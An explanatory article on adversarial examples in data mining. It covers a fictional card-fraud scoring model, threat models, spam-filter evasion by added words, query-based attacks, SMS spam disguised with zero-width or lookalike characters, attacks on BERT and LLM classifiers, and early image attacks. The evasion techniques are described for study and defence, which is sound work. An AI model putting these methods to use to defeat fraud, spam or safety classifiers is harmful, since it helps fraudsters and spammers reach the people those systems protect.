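# Adversarial examples in data mining: how altered inputs defeat deployed models

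## What an adversarial example is and why data mining has adversaries

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output, while the input still serves that person's purpose. A spam email with innocent words added is an adversarial example if the filter lets it through and it still advertises the product. Other examples are a photograph whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly so that an image classifier mislabels the object, and a malicious program with idle code added to get past a virus scanner. The study of such attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

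Early work on adversarial examples came out of data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of records, although much of the literature concerns images. Firms use those patterns to sort, score or rank new records. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to studies of spam filters in 2004 and dispute the common view that it began ten years later with image recognition.

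### Data that react to the model

Ordinary data mining assumes that the data do not change in response to the model. An analyst fits a model to past records, tests it on records held back from the fitting, and expects new records to come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions. This assumption does little harm when nobody has a stake in the prediction, as with a rainfall forecast, which has no effect on the rain.

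The assumption fails when someone gains from a wrong answer. Spammers earn money from messages that reach an inbox, so they rewrite the ones that do not. Card thieves avoid the patterns that gave earlier thieves away. Website owners add links and text to climb in search rankings, search companies change the ranking formula in response, and the owners adapt again. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) lists all three cases and observes that essentially all data-mining algorithms ignored such opponents.

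Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. For example, the number of links to a web page is a fairly good sign of its quality until page owners learn that it is used to judge their pages. On this view, hand-written rules and human inspectors have the same weakness as learned models.

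### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as fraud or genuine. Each input is a row of numbers, called features, from which the classifier typically computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Every possible input can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the score equals the threshold, and crossing it changes the label.

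Take a fictional bank that screens card payments. Its model adds up points:

- 0.002 for every dollar of the amount;
- 1 if the card has never paid from this device before;
- 0.5 if the payment takes place between midnight and 6 a.m.;
- 0.3 for each other payment on the card in the past 24 hours.

The bank blocks any payment that scores 2 or more. Blocking a genuine payment is a false positive ("positive" meaning an alarm), and letting a fraud through is a false negative. Raising the threshold to 3 would block fewer genuine payments but miss more fraud. The bank has to balance these two errors, whereas a thief cares only about producing false negatives.

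### The attack as a search problem

Suppose a thief holds a stolen card and wants to buy $900 worth of goods for resale, at 3 a.m., from a phone new to the card, an hour after one other payment. The score is 1.8 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 3.6, and the bank blocks it. The thief now needs a different payment, one that passes and is still worth making. In general terms, an attacker who starts from an input x looks for an altered input x′ such that

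f(x′) = t,  c(x, x′) ≤ ε,  and x′ ∈ F(x).

Here f is the classifier and t is the label the attacker wants. The function c(x, x′) gives the cost of turning x into x′, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most the attacker can or will spend. F(x) is the set of feasible examples, which are altered inputs that could exist as valid records or working objects. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) states the problem in nearly this form for tabular data, meaning records with columns such as amounts, dates and categories.

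Say that waiting until the afternoon costs the thief $5, because the owner may cancel the card in the meantime. Software that imitates the owner's usual phone costs $60, and every dollar taken off the purchase costs a dollar of takings. If nobody else uses the card while the thief waits, there are four ways through:

| What the thief changes | Largest payment that passes | Total cost of the change |
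|---|---|---|
| Amount only | $99 | $801 |
| Hour and amount | $349 | $556 |
| Device and amount | $599 | $361 |
| Hour, device and amount | $849 | $116 |

A thief with a budget of $400 can choose between the two cheapest changes, and a thief with a budget of $100 has no adversarial example. The budget rises with the value of the goods. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, so if the goods are worth $900 and the thief insists on a profit of at least $500, ε is $400. Using a single ε for every input, the usual practice with images, therefore fits fraud badly.

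*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes two ways to search for an adversarial example. Researchers can fix the budget ε and look for the x′ within it that maximizes the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error. Or they can look for the smallest change that succeeds, which for the thief is the $849 payment. They can then measure how well a model resists by averaging the worst loss within the budget or the size of the smallest successful change. Many experiments instead report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

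A model's worst-case performance can rarely be measured exactly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an analyst can estimate average performance from a few hundred random cases, but worst-case performance depends on the best attack anyone could make. A complete search is possible with four features but not with an image of 150,000 numbers, so an attacker usually searches the image by following the model's gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If that search fails, an adversarial example may still exist.

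### Norms, costs and rules

For images, the budget usually limits a norm, a measure of the size of the perturbation x′ − x. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this budget in *Position* as their example of a simple threat model. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms measure the total change instead, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers have changed.

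These limits replace a person's judgement about whether the correct label has changed. If the change is small enough, a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, and any other label is an error. All pixels also share the same units, so their changes can be compared.

Payments have no such common unit. In the bank's raw data, changing the device from new to familiar (1 to 0) is as large a change as taking a dollar off the amount, although the thief pays $60 to change the device. Rescaling the columns doesn't solve this, because somebody must then decide how many dollars equal one device, which amounts to choosing a cost function. A cost function can also assign a higher cost to an increase than to a decrease, which a norm cannot. Kireev and colleagues add that imperceptibility may not matter, since a thief who gets a $2,000 payment past the detector instead of a $200 one still gains even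 if the difference is easy to see.

Under their proposal, the bank has to estimate what the thief's changes cost. A lower bound is enough, since a model that withstands an attacker with cheap tools also withstands one who pays more for the same tools.

Attackers who alter emails or programs must often preserve their function, so that the message still sells and the malicious program still does its damage. Gilmer and colleagues arrange attackers by how much freedom they have, from those whose changes must go unnoticed, through those who must only preserve some content, to those who can submit anything. In one of their cases, an attacker illegally streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright detector. The viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate odd cropping, so a limit on visible change describes the situation badly. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that research on defences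 against small perturbations had mostly studied toy games unrelated to any particular security concern.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but still defend them. They argue that resisting small perturbations does not make a model safe, but that a model that cannot resist them will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. The argument is persuasive for images, where nearly every small change is possible, but weaker for records, because the small change that defeats the model may produce an invalid record.

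### Threat models

The formula does not specify the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, nobody can test the claim that a model is robust, because any successful attack might fall outside the attacks the model's makers had in mind.

The card thief wants the model to make one kind of error, labelling fraud as genuine. Biggio and Roli call this an integrity violation, in which the system keeps working normally for everyone else. Another attacker might violate availability by causing so many false alarms that customers cannot pay, or might probe the model to extract private information about the people in its training data. When a classifier has more than two labels, most authors also distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label.

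In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A thief who had the bank's list of points could work out the table above without testing any payments on the bank. In a black-box attack, the thief doesn't have the list and either learns only from the model's outputs or prepares the attack on a surrogate model, a substitute trained on similar payment records that the thief has collected. The thief finds an altered payment that fools the surrogate, then tries it on the bank. This works to the extent that adversarial examples have transferability, meaning that an input made to fool one model tends to fool another. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when an attacker knows which features a model uses but not its parameters.

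Biggio and Roli point out that a black-box attacker still knows what the system is for and roughly what kind of data it reads. Any thief can guess, for example, that a fraud detector uses the payment amount. But learning more from a bank's responses is slow and expensive. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, note that each stolen card costs money, that testing a card may get it blocked, and that an accepted payment proves little when a human investigator may stop the card later. According to *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), research tends to treat attackers' knowledge and capability as either present or absent, rather than as matters of degree.

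Defenders do best to follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to learned models and ask that every defence be tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence.

The third part, capability, determines whether the attack is evasion or poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to an already trained model, as the thief does with the 3 a.m. purchase. A poisoning attack changes the data from which the model learns. The thief's associates might make thousands of small night-time payments that nobody reports, so that at the next retraining the bank's model learns to give fewer points for the hour. Lunghi and colleagues consider this very hard in practice because there are so many genuine payments, but they add that frequent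 retraining gives recent data more weight and may make it feasible.

### What the model reads and what the attacker can touch

The bank's model receives only four numbers, which the bank's software computes from each payment. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) uses "problem space" for the real objects (emails, programs, payments) and "feature space" for the rows of numbers. A feature mapping φ converts an object z into its row of numbers x, so φ(z) = x.

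An attacker can often calculate a change most easily in feature space but has to make it in problem space, and φ usually has no inverse. Several objects can share the same row of numbers, and some rows match no object. For example, a search over the bank's features might return a change in "other payments in the past 24 hours" from 1 to 0.4. No payment has that value, and the thief cannot undo a purchase made an hour ago. Some features are not available to the attacker at all. Lunghi and colleagues mention the recent number of frauds at a payment terminal, which customers and thieves generally do not know. With images, the difficulty nearly disappears if the attacker can edit the file, because the pixels are the features.

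Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack on real objects. The attacker must have the means to make the change, and the object must keep its function, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any processing that comes before the model. Even then, a change meant to alter one feature can alter others. If the thief waits until the afternoon to avoid the 0.5 points for the hour, the card's owner may buy lunch, which adds 0.3 points and pushes the $849 payment back over the threshold.

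### Errors, noise and drift

Models also make errors when there is no attacker. A customer on holiday who buys a $500 flight at 3 a.m. from a new phone scores 2.5, and the bank blocks a legitimate payment. A thief who happens to spend $400 in the afternoon scores 1.8 and gets through without having altered anything. An adversarial example differs from these errors because someone altered the input to cause the mistake, though the input's values may not show it. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that altered inputs are a separate security problem, since an attacker can often do just as well with an error the model makes on unaltered input. For a defender, the practical difference is how often the errors occur. An error rate measured on past payments shows how often the model fails by chance, but a thief who finds a weak spot can use it repeatedly.

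Random testing can therefore miss faults that an attacker would find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that when the decision boundary is not too curved, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the label, where d is the number of features. The shortest path to the boundary lies in one particular direction, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to it, so most of the noise does not move the input towards the boundary. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the factor is about 388. For the bank's four features, it is only 2. A model can therefore classify a photograph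 correctly despite heavy random noise and still fail under a far smaller change chosen to fool it.

Natural change in the data, called concept drift, looks more like an attack because it also makes a deployed model worse over time. For example, payment amounts rise before Christmas, and customers buy new phones. The bank can catch up by retraining on recent payments because shoppers, unlike thieves, don't choose their purchases with its point system in mind. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) expresses this difference by replacing the fixed distribution D of ordinary learning with D(θ), which depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. The framework also covers effects without deceit, as when a bank predicts that a borrower will default, charges more interest for that reason, and so makes default more likely.

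Retraining can still work against data of this kind under certain conditions. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data shift only mildly when the model changes; otherwise it may never settle. The size of the shift depends on the cost c(x, x′). *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) explains that people who can alter their features at low cost respond most strongly to a new model. If the fictional bank doubled the points for an unfamiliar device, honest customers would keep buying phones at the same rate, but every thief who could afford the $60 software would buy it.

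## Spam filters: the first formal studies

By 2003 spammers were already altering their messages to get past filters. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, lists tricks such as "v.ia.g.ra" and words split by HTML comments. A mail program hides the comments from the reader, but a simple filter no longer recognises the word. Spammers also padded their messages with ordinary English words, because they knew many filters scored a message word by word. Fawcett recommended spam to data-mining researchers partly because anyone can collect and share it, whereas companies rarely release records of real fraud.

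### The filter and the spammer as players

A year later, Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between the operator of a filter and a spammer. Each player assigns a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to every combination of the label the filter gives a message and the correct label. In their experiments, the operator gains 1 for each correct label and loses 1 for each spam message that gets through. The operator loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message blocked. The spammer gains 20 for each spam message delivered and nothing for a blocked one.

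The players try to maximise their average utilities:

Operator: U_C = Σ P(x, y) [u_C(C(A(x)), y) − V(x)]

Spammer: U_A = Σ P(x, y) [u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

The sums run over all messages x and their true labels y, and P(x, y) is how often each combination occurs. A(x) is the message after any changes by the spammer (legitimate mail stays as it is), and C is the filter. W is the spammer's cost of making the changes, including any sales lost because the advertisement is weaker. V is the operator's cost of measuring the features. It is close to zero for email, but Dalvi and colleagues included it for fields such as counter-terrorism, where collecting a feature may take many people and expensive equipment.

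Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every change to a message either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. But finding an equilibrium is generally infeasible because there are too many possible filters. Ten words that are each present or absent make 1,024 different messages, and there are 2^1024 ways to label them, a number with 309 digits. Spammers also do not play perfectly, as an equilibrium requires. Dalvi and colleagues therefore analysed a single round, in which the operator trains a filter on unaltered mail, the spammer finds the best reply to it, and the operator then finds the best reply to the spammer.

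### The cheapest disguise

The filter in the first step is naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent of each other. The score of a message is its log-odds:

LO(x) = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

A word found in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to a message's spam score, while a word found in 1% of spam and 3% of legitimate messages subtracts ln 3, or about 1.1.

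The threshold follows from the operator's utilities. When blocking a legitimate message costs 10, the filter should block only messages that are more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. At a cost of 1,000, the ratio rises to about 500. The amount by which a message exceeds the threshold is its gap, and the spammer has to close the gap as cheaply as possible. If the spammer can only add words, the problem is:

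minimise Σ Wᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ ΔLOᵢδᵢ ≥ gap(x), with every δᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

Here δᵢ is 1 if the spammer adds word i and 0 otherwise, Wᵢ is the cost of adding that word, and ΔLOᵢ is the amount by which it lowers the score. This is an integer program because each δᵢ must be 0 or 1.

Suppose an advertisement for watches has a gap of 3.0. The spammer can add "agenda", which lowers the score by 1.2, "seminar" (1.0) and "thanks" (0.9), at a cost of one unit per word. The first two words lower the score by only 2.2, but all three lower it by 3.1, so the message passes. The spammer gains 20 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 17. If no available word lowered the score by more than 1.2, closing a gap above 24 would take more than 20 words and cost more than the spammer would gain. Dalvi and colleagues use this bound to rule out such messages without a search.

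When every word costs the same, the spammer can add the strongest words first. If costs differ, this can waste money, and so can starting with the word that closes the most of the gap per unit of cost. Suppose the gap is 3.0, and one word closes 2.0 of it for 2 units, a second closes all of it for 3.5 units, and a third closes 1.0 for 2 units. The first word is the best value, but a spammer who buys it needs another and pays at least 4 units in total, while the second word alone costs 3.5. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues make it manageable by rounding the scores to small steps and building the solution from the cheapest ways to close part of the gap.

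### A filter that expects the disguise

The operator can work out the same disguises as the spammer. The improved filter therefore replaces the ordinary probability of seeing message x′ among spam with

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

The watch advertisement arrives with "agenda", "seminar" and "thanks" in it and scores 0.1 below the threshold. Removing any one of these words raises the score above the threshold again. This is true of every cheapest disguise, because a spammer who pays for each word adds only the words that are needed. Removing a single word from a legitimate message that passes by a wide margin does not have this effect. The filter looks for words whose removal would push the message over the threshold, adds up the probabilities of the spam messages that could have been disguised this way, and blocks the message if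 the total is high enough.

The formula also changes how the filter treats messages above the threshold. A spammer would have disguised such a message if doing so were easy. When it would have been easy, the filter therefore classifies the message as legitimate and delivers it, which reduces false positives.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. They let the spammer add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed at the lowest and highest penalties for blocking legitimate mail.

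| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter, penalty 10 | Adversary-aware filter, penalty 10 | Ordinary filter, penalty 1,000 | Adversary-aware filter, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported | 165 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

Adding words to spam got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the adversary-aware filter recovered almost all of the lost performance. Replacing words with synonyms was a weaker attack because most words have few synonyms, but the adversary-aware filter recovered less of that loss. With the penalty set at 10, false positives fell from 2 to 0 in the added-word attack and from 2 to 1 in the synonym attack.

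The results are impressive, but they cover only the one spammer the filter was built for. The legitimate mail all came from one academic list, so it was unusually uniform. The filter produced no false positives in 2,412 messages, but the true rate could still be about 0.1%, and mail from ordinary inboxes could well produce more.

### Repeated rounds and natural drift

In practice, spammers and filter operators both keep adapting. Dalvi and colleagues simulated this on Ling-Spam. In each round, the spammer learned a new naive Bayes model from the filter's decisions, and the operator responded. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never settled, and the operator's average utility alternated between two values.

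The oscillation occurs because each retraining changes which words lower a message's spam score. In one round the spammer adds "agenda" to many messages. When the operator retrains the filter, "agenda" is common in spam and no longer lowers the score, so the spammer switches to other words. At the next retraining only legitimate messages contain "agenda", so it lowers the score again and the spammer goes back to it.

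Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett describes a sudden flood of advertisements in April 2003 for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, and notes that the word "christmas" surges late in the year. He also combined an archive of spam with his own legitimate mail and estimated that spam's share of each week's messages ranged from about 67% to 99% during 2002.

Retraining on recent mail copes with this kind of drift, as it does with the bank's Christmas shoppers. It works badly against the spammer in the game, who abandons a word as soon as the filter has learned it. Dalvi and colleagues trained filters on Ling-Spam and applied them to a different collection of 1,431 emails. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection. The complete change of topic did far less harm than 20 well-chosen words, which had defeated the ordinary filter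 entirely.

### Learning from yes-or-no answers

The spammer in this game knows every weight in the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call that assumption unrealistic and study an attacker who must learn by experiment. This attacker can open an account behind the filter, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. Each message is a membership query, which reveals only whether the filter blocks or delivers that message. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, and tries to disguise the spam with few changes and a feasible number of queries. This may take far less information than copying the whole filter.

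Their analysis covers linear classifiers, which score an input by adding up weights, as naive Bayes and the bank's points model do. The basic tool is the sign witness, a pair of messages that differ in a single feature and get different labels. If the filter delivers the watch advertisement with "agenda" in it and blocks the same text without the word, then "agenda" must lower the score. To find a first witness, the attacker turns a blocked message into a delivered one, one word at a time. The messages just before and after the label changes form the witness. With n features, this takes at most n queries.

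Features with continuous values are easy to attack. The attacker raises or lowers one feature until the label changes, which reveals that feature's weight relative to the others. If cost grows in proportion to the size of each change, the lowest-cost evasion alters only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get as close to the lowest possible cost as desired, using a number of queries that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

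Words are harder because they are either present or absent. If a word lowers the score by 0.01, the attacker can see its effect only in a message within 0.01 of the threshold. Finding a combination of other words that brings a message that close may take an enormous search. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a word has a sign witness is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it.

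The attacker can do without this information. The search begins with the delivered message and counts how many words differ from the advertisement the spammer would ideally send. Each difference costs one unit. The attacker then repeats two moves and keeps every result that the filter still delivers:

- undo a change;
- replace two changes with a single new one.

When neither move works any longer, the search stops. Lowd and Meek proved that the resulting disguise costs at most twice the minimum.

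The watch advertisement shows why. Its gap is 3.0, and "agenda", "seminar" and "thanks" close it. Suppose the search has reached a disguise with seven other words, each of which lowers the score by 0.44. Together they lower it by 3.08, and the attacker can't remove any of them, because six lower it by only 2.64. Those six form three pairs, each of which lowers the score by 0.88. But since three words can close a gap of 3.0, at least one of them must lower the score by 1.0 or more, so the attacker can always replace a pair with that word. The same argument applies whenever the current disguise has more than twice as many changes as the best one. In this case the search continues until only "agenda", "seminar" and "thanks" are left.

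It can also stop too early. For example, four words worth 0.76 each lower the score by 3.04. Removing one of them fails, and so does replacing two of them, worth 1.52 together, with "agenda", worth 1.2. The spammer therefore uses four words when three would be enough, which is within the guarantee.

Lowd and Meek tested a version of this search that needs fewer queries. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, another linear method, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features. The attacker knew only a list of English words and ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

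| Filter | Attacker's word list | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 9,000 |

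The median disguise needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible, and the worst needed 50% more. Using a short word list cut the number of queries by about 90% but made the disguise somewhat longer. The maximum entropy filter was easier to fool because it had more words with large weights, so fewer changes were enough.

The table leaves out the runs that failed. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, the attacker never found a first sign witness. The attacker could change only the body of the message, and in these runs other features, such as the subject line, determined the label. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer would succeed by starting from a different pair of messages. They had also set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, far more than most users would accept. A filter with fewer false positives has a higher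 threshold, so spammers don't have to lower a message's score as much to get it through.

### Costs, queries and a filter that stands still

The adversary-aware filter depends on knowing how the spammer calculates costs. Dalvi and colleagues admit that neither side would know the other's figures exactly, but think that a rough guess is plausible. Small departures from the model can still matter. Suppose the spammer adds two more words to the watch advertisement, worth 0.8 and 0.7. The message is now 1.6 below the threshold and would stay below it without any one of the added words. It is therefore no longer a lowest-cost disguise of any message, so under the formula the filter delivers it. The spammer's cost rises from 3 units to 5, but the gain is still 20.

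A spammer who sends the original advertisement unaltered does even better, because the formula implies that no spammer would have sent it in that form, and the filter lets it through. An operator could catch such messages by running the ordinary filter alongside the new one, but the ordinary filter's false positives would return. Dalvi and colleagues list opponents who play imperfectly among the problems for future work.

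The assumed penalty of one unit per word is also doubtful. Fawcett notes that spammers arranged their padding so that mail programs would discard it or display it unobtrusively. Hidden words do not weaken the advertisement, so a spammer can add as many as the filter will process. They do leave traces, however, such as false HTML tags and stray punctuation, which some filters of the time stripped out before processing the text and counted as extra evidence of spam.

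Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker can send queries without penalty. Sending 261,000 test messages to disguise one advertisement seems excessive, but they suggest running the queries in parallel, and the attacker needs fewer queries per message if the same words work for a whole campaign, as they probably do. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) summarises a companion study by Lowd and Meek of "good word" attacks, which add words typical of legitimate mail. Relatively few such words got about half of the blocked spam through. The provider may, however, notice a long run of nearly identical messages, a defence that has been studied more closely for malware.

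A spammer can also avoid querying the target filter by preparing the attack on a surrogate model. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, used a simple linear filter to find suitable words, then added them to spam aimed at filters built on GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. They report that both were susceptible. This finding is limited because the models processed only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so a few words near the beginning could make up much of the input.

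The filter must also stay the same while the attacker studies it. Lowd and Meek leave open whether what the attacker learns would still help after the filter is retrained. The oscillating game suggests that some of it would, because words that stop working can become useful again after a few retrainings.

### Current filters and altered text

Later filters replaced the sum of word weights with neural networks, which take the order and context of words into account. The original good-word attack is less effective against these filters but still works. Hotoğlu and colleagues trained six neural filters on a standard collection of emails from the company Enron and tested several ways of altering messages. When they added one innocent-looking sentence to each of 3,247 spam messages, the number missed by DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, rose from 162 to 519. For an LSTM, an older kind of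 network that reads text in sequence, the number rose from 39 to 90.

Misspelling the words most typical of spam worked much better. Hotoğlu and colleagues used the LSTM's scores to identify these words and inserted random letters into them. DistilBERT then missed 2,379 of the 3,247 messages, and the LSTM missed 2,395. The attack on DistilBERT is an example of transferability, since the words were selected using the LSTM's scores. Synonyms had little effect, unlike in the 2004 experiment, partly because many of the selected words had no synonyms.

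In the most thorough recent test, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent altered spam texts to three filtering apps on real phones and also tested models on a computer. Some of their changes were visible, such as a space or a wrong letter in a typical spam word. They also made invisible changes by inserting zero-width characters or replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. The reader sees the original message, but the filter receives different character codes. Both invisible methods survived delivery to Android phones and iPhones. Another method, which uses control characters to reverse the order of the text, did not survive delivery, although it had worked well in offline tests.

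The table shows the percentage of spam that each filter caught. The test messages came from a set of 300, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Filter | Unaltered | Spaces in words | Zero-width characters | Lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 89.6 | 47.3 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| SMS Shield (app) | 78.5 | 51.4 | 45.2 | 42.7 |
| VeroSMS (app) | 79.3 | 54.8 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| Linear filter on word counts | 76.8 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
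| BERT | 99.0 | 94.1 | 94.9 | 41.3 |
| BERT after adversarial training | 97.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 99.5 |

The linear filter, the one most similar to those from 2004 and 2005, did worst. BERT withstood every change except lookalike letters. Adversarial training, which adds altered messages to the training data, fixed that weakness too, but only because the added messages included lookalikes. When Salman and colleagues trained BERT on only inserted letters and zero-width characters, it caught at least 96% of spam with other visible changes but only 79.7% of spam with lookalike letters. A filter trained against known tricks may therefore remain weak against a new kind. An operator could also try converting lookalikes back to Latin letters before filtering, much as the filters Fawcett described removed false HTML tags.

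Salman and colleagues also combined the partly hardened BERT with two other models and blocked a message if any of the three classified it as spam. This raised the catch rate for spam with lookalike letters to 88.6%, but the combination also blocked 2.94% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.82% for the fully hardened BERT alone. The difference matters most when spam is rare. If 5% of messages are spam, Salman and colleagues calculate that about 14% of the messages the fully hardened BERT blocks are legitimate. The same calculation gives 36% for the combination.

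Large language models may catch altered spam without special training. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), GPT-4 caught between 98.7% and 99.7% of altered spam texts, at least matching its rate on the originals. Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights, caught between 95.9% and 99.5%. These figures cover only spam, so they don't show how many legitimate messages the models would block.

Emails are harder for these models, even with their spelling intact. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used a language model to rewrite 3,300 emails in six ways each, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 2.5 classify all the versions as phishing, spam or legitimate mail. Gemini labelled 61% of the emails correctly in all seven versions and 14% in none. For the remaining quarter, the result depended on the wording, so a sender who tried several versions could pick one that passed.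 Rewriting did not lower Gemini's overall accuracy. Its main weakness was in recognising spam, which had little to do with disguise. It identified only 29% of the spam and labelled most of the rest legitimate, because unwanted advertising and ordinary marketing look much alike.

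## Image classifiers: small changes, large errors

Unlike a spammer, who changes one feature completely by adding a word to a message, someone who edits an image can change thousands of features slightly, and the small changes add up. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel.

### The discovery

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, describes an attack on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The digits were grey images of 28 by 28 pixels from MNIST, a standard collection. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted pixel values much as the fictional bank adds up points. The attack changed the image in small steps along the gradient of the score until the classifier labelled a 3 as a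 7. The changes could total at most 5,000 grey levels, equivalent to turning about 20 black pixels white. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7, but nobody claimed that the change was hard to see. Biggio and Roli later described these digits as the first adversarial examples against nonlinear learning algorithms, although the classifier in the published digit experiment was linear.

The invisible changes came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who also introduced the term "adversarial example". They studied deep neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces the wrong label:

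minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1.

No practical method solves this problem exactly for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's loss for the label l, and adjusting the weight.

The search succeeded on every image tested. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled a range of altered photographs "ostrich". The changes averaged 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of 255 steps. Random noise did far less harm. On MNIST, noise that made the handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large left none.

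Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples can transfer between models. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the changes to the images by about 60%, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. An attacker could therefore prepare images on a surrogate model without any of the target's training data.

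### A one-step attack from a linear score

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single calculation. It starts from a linear score:

s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

Here wᵢ is the weight of pixel value xᵢ and b is a constant. If the attacker adds ηᵢ to each pixel value, the score changes by Σ wᵢηᵢ. Suppose no value may change by more than ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so η = ε sign(w). Every term in the sum is then positive, and the score rises by

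ε Σ |wᵢ| = εmn,

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the mean absolute weight.

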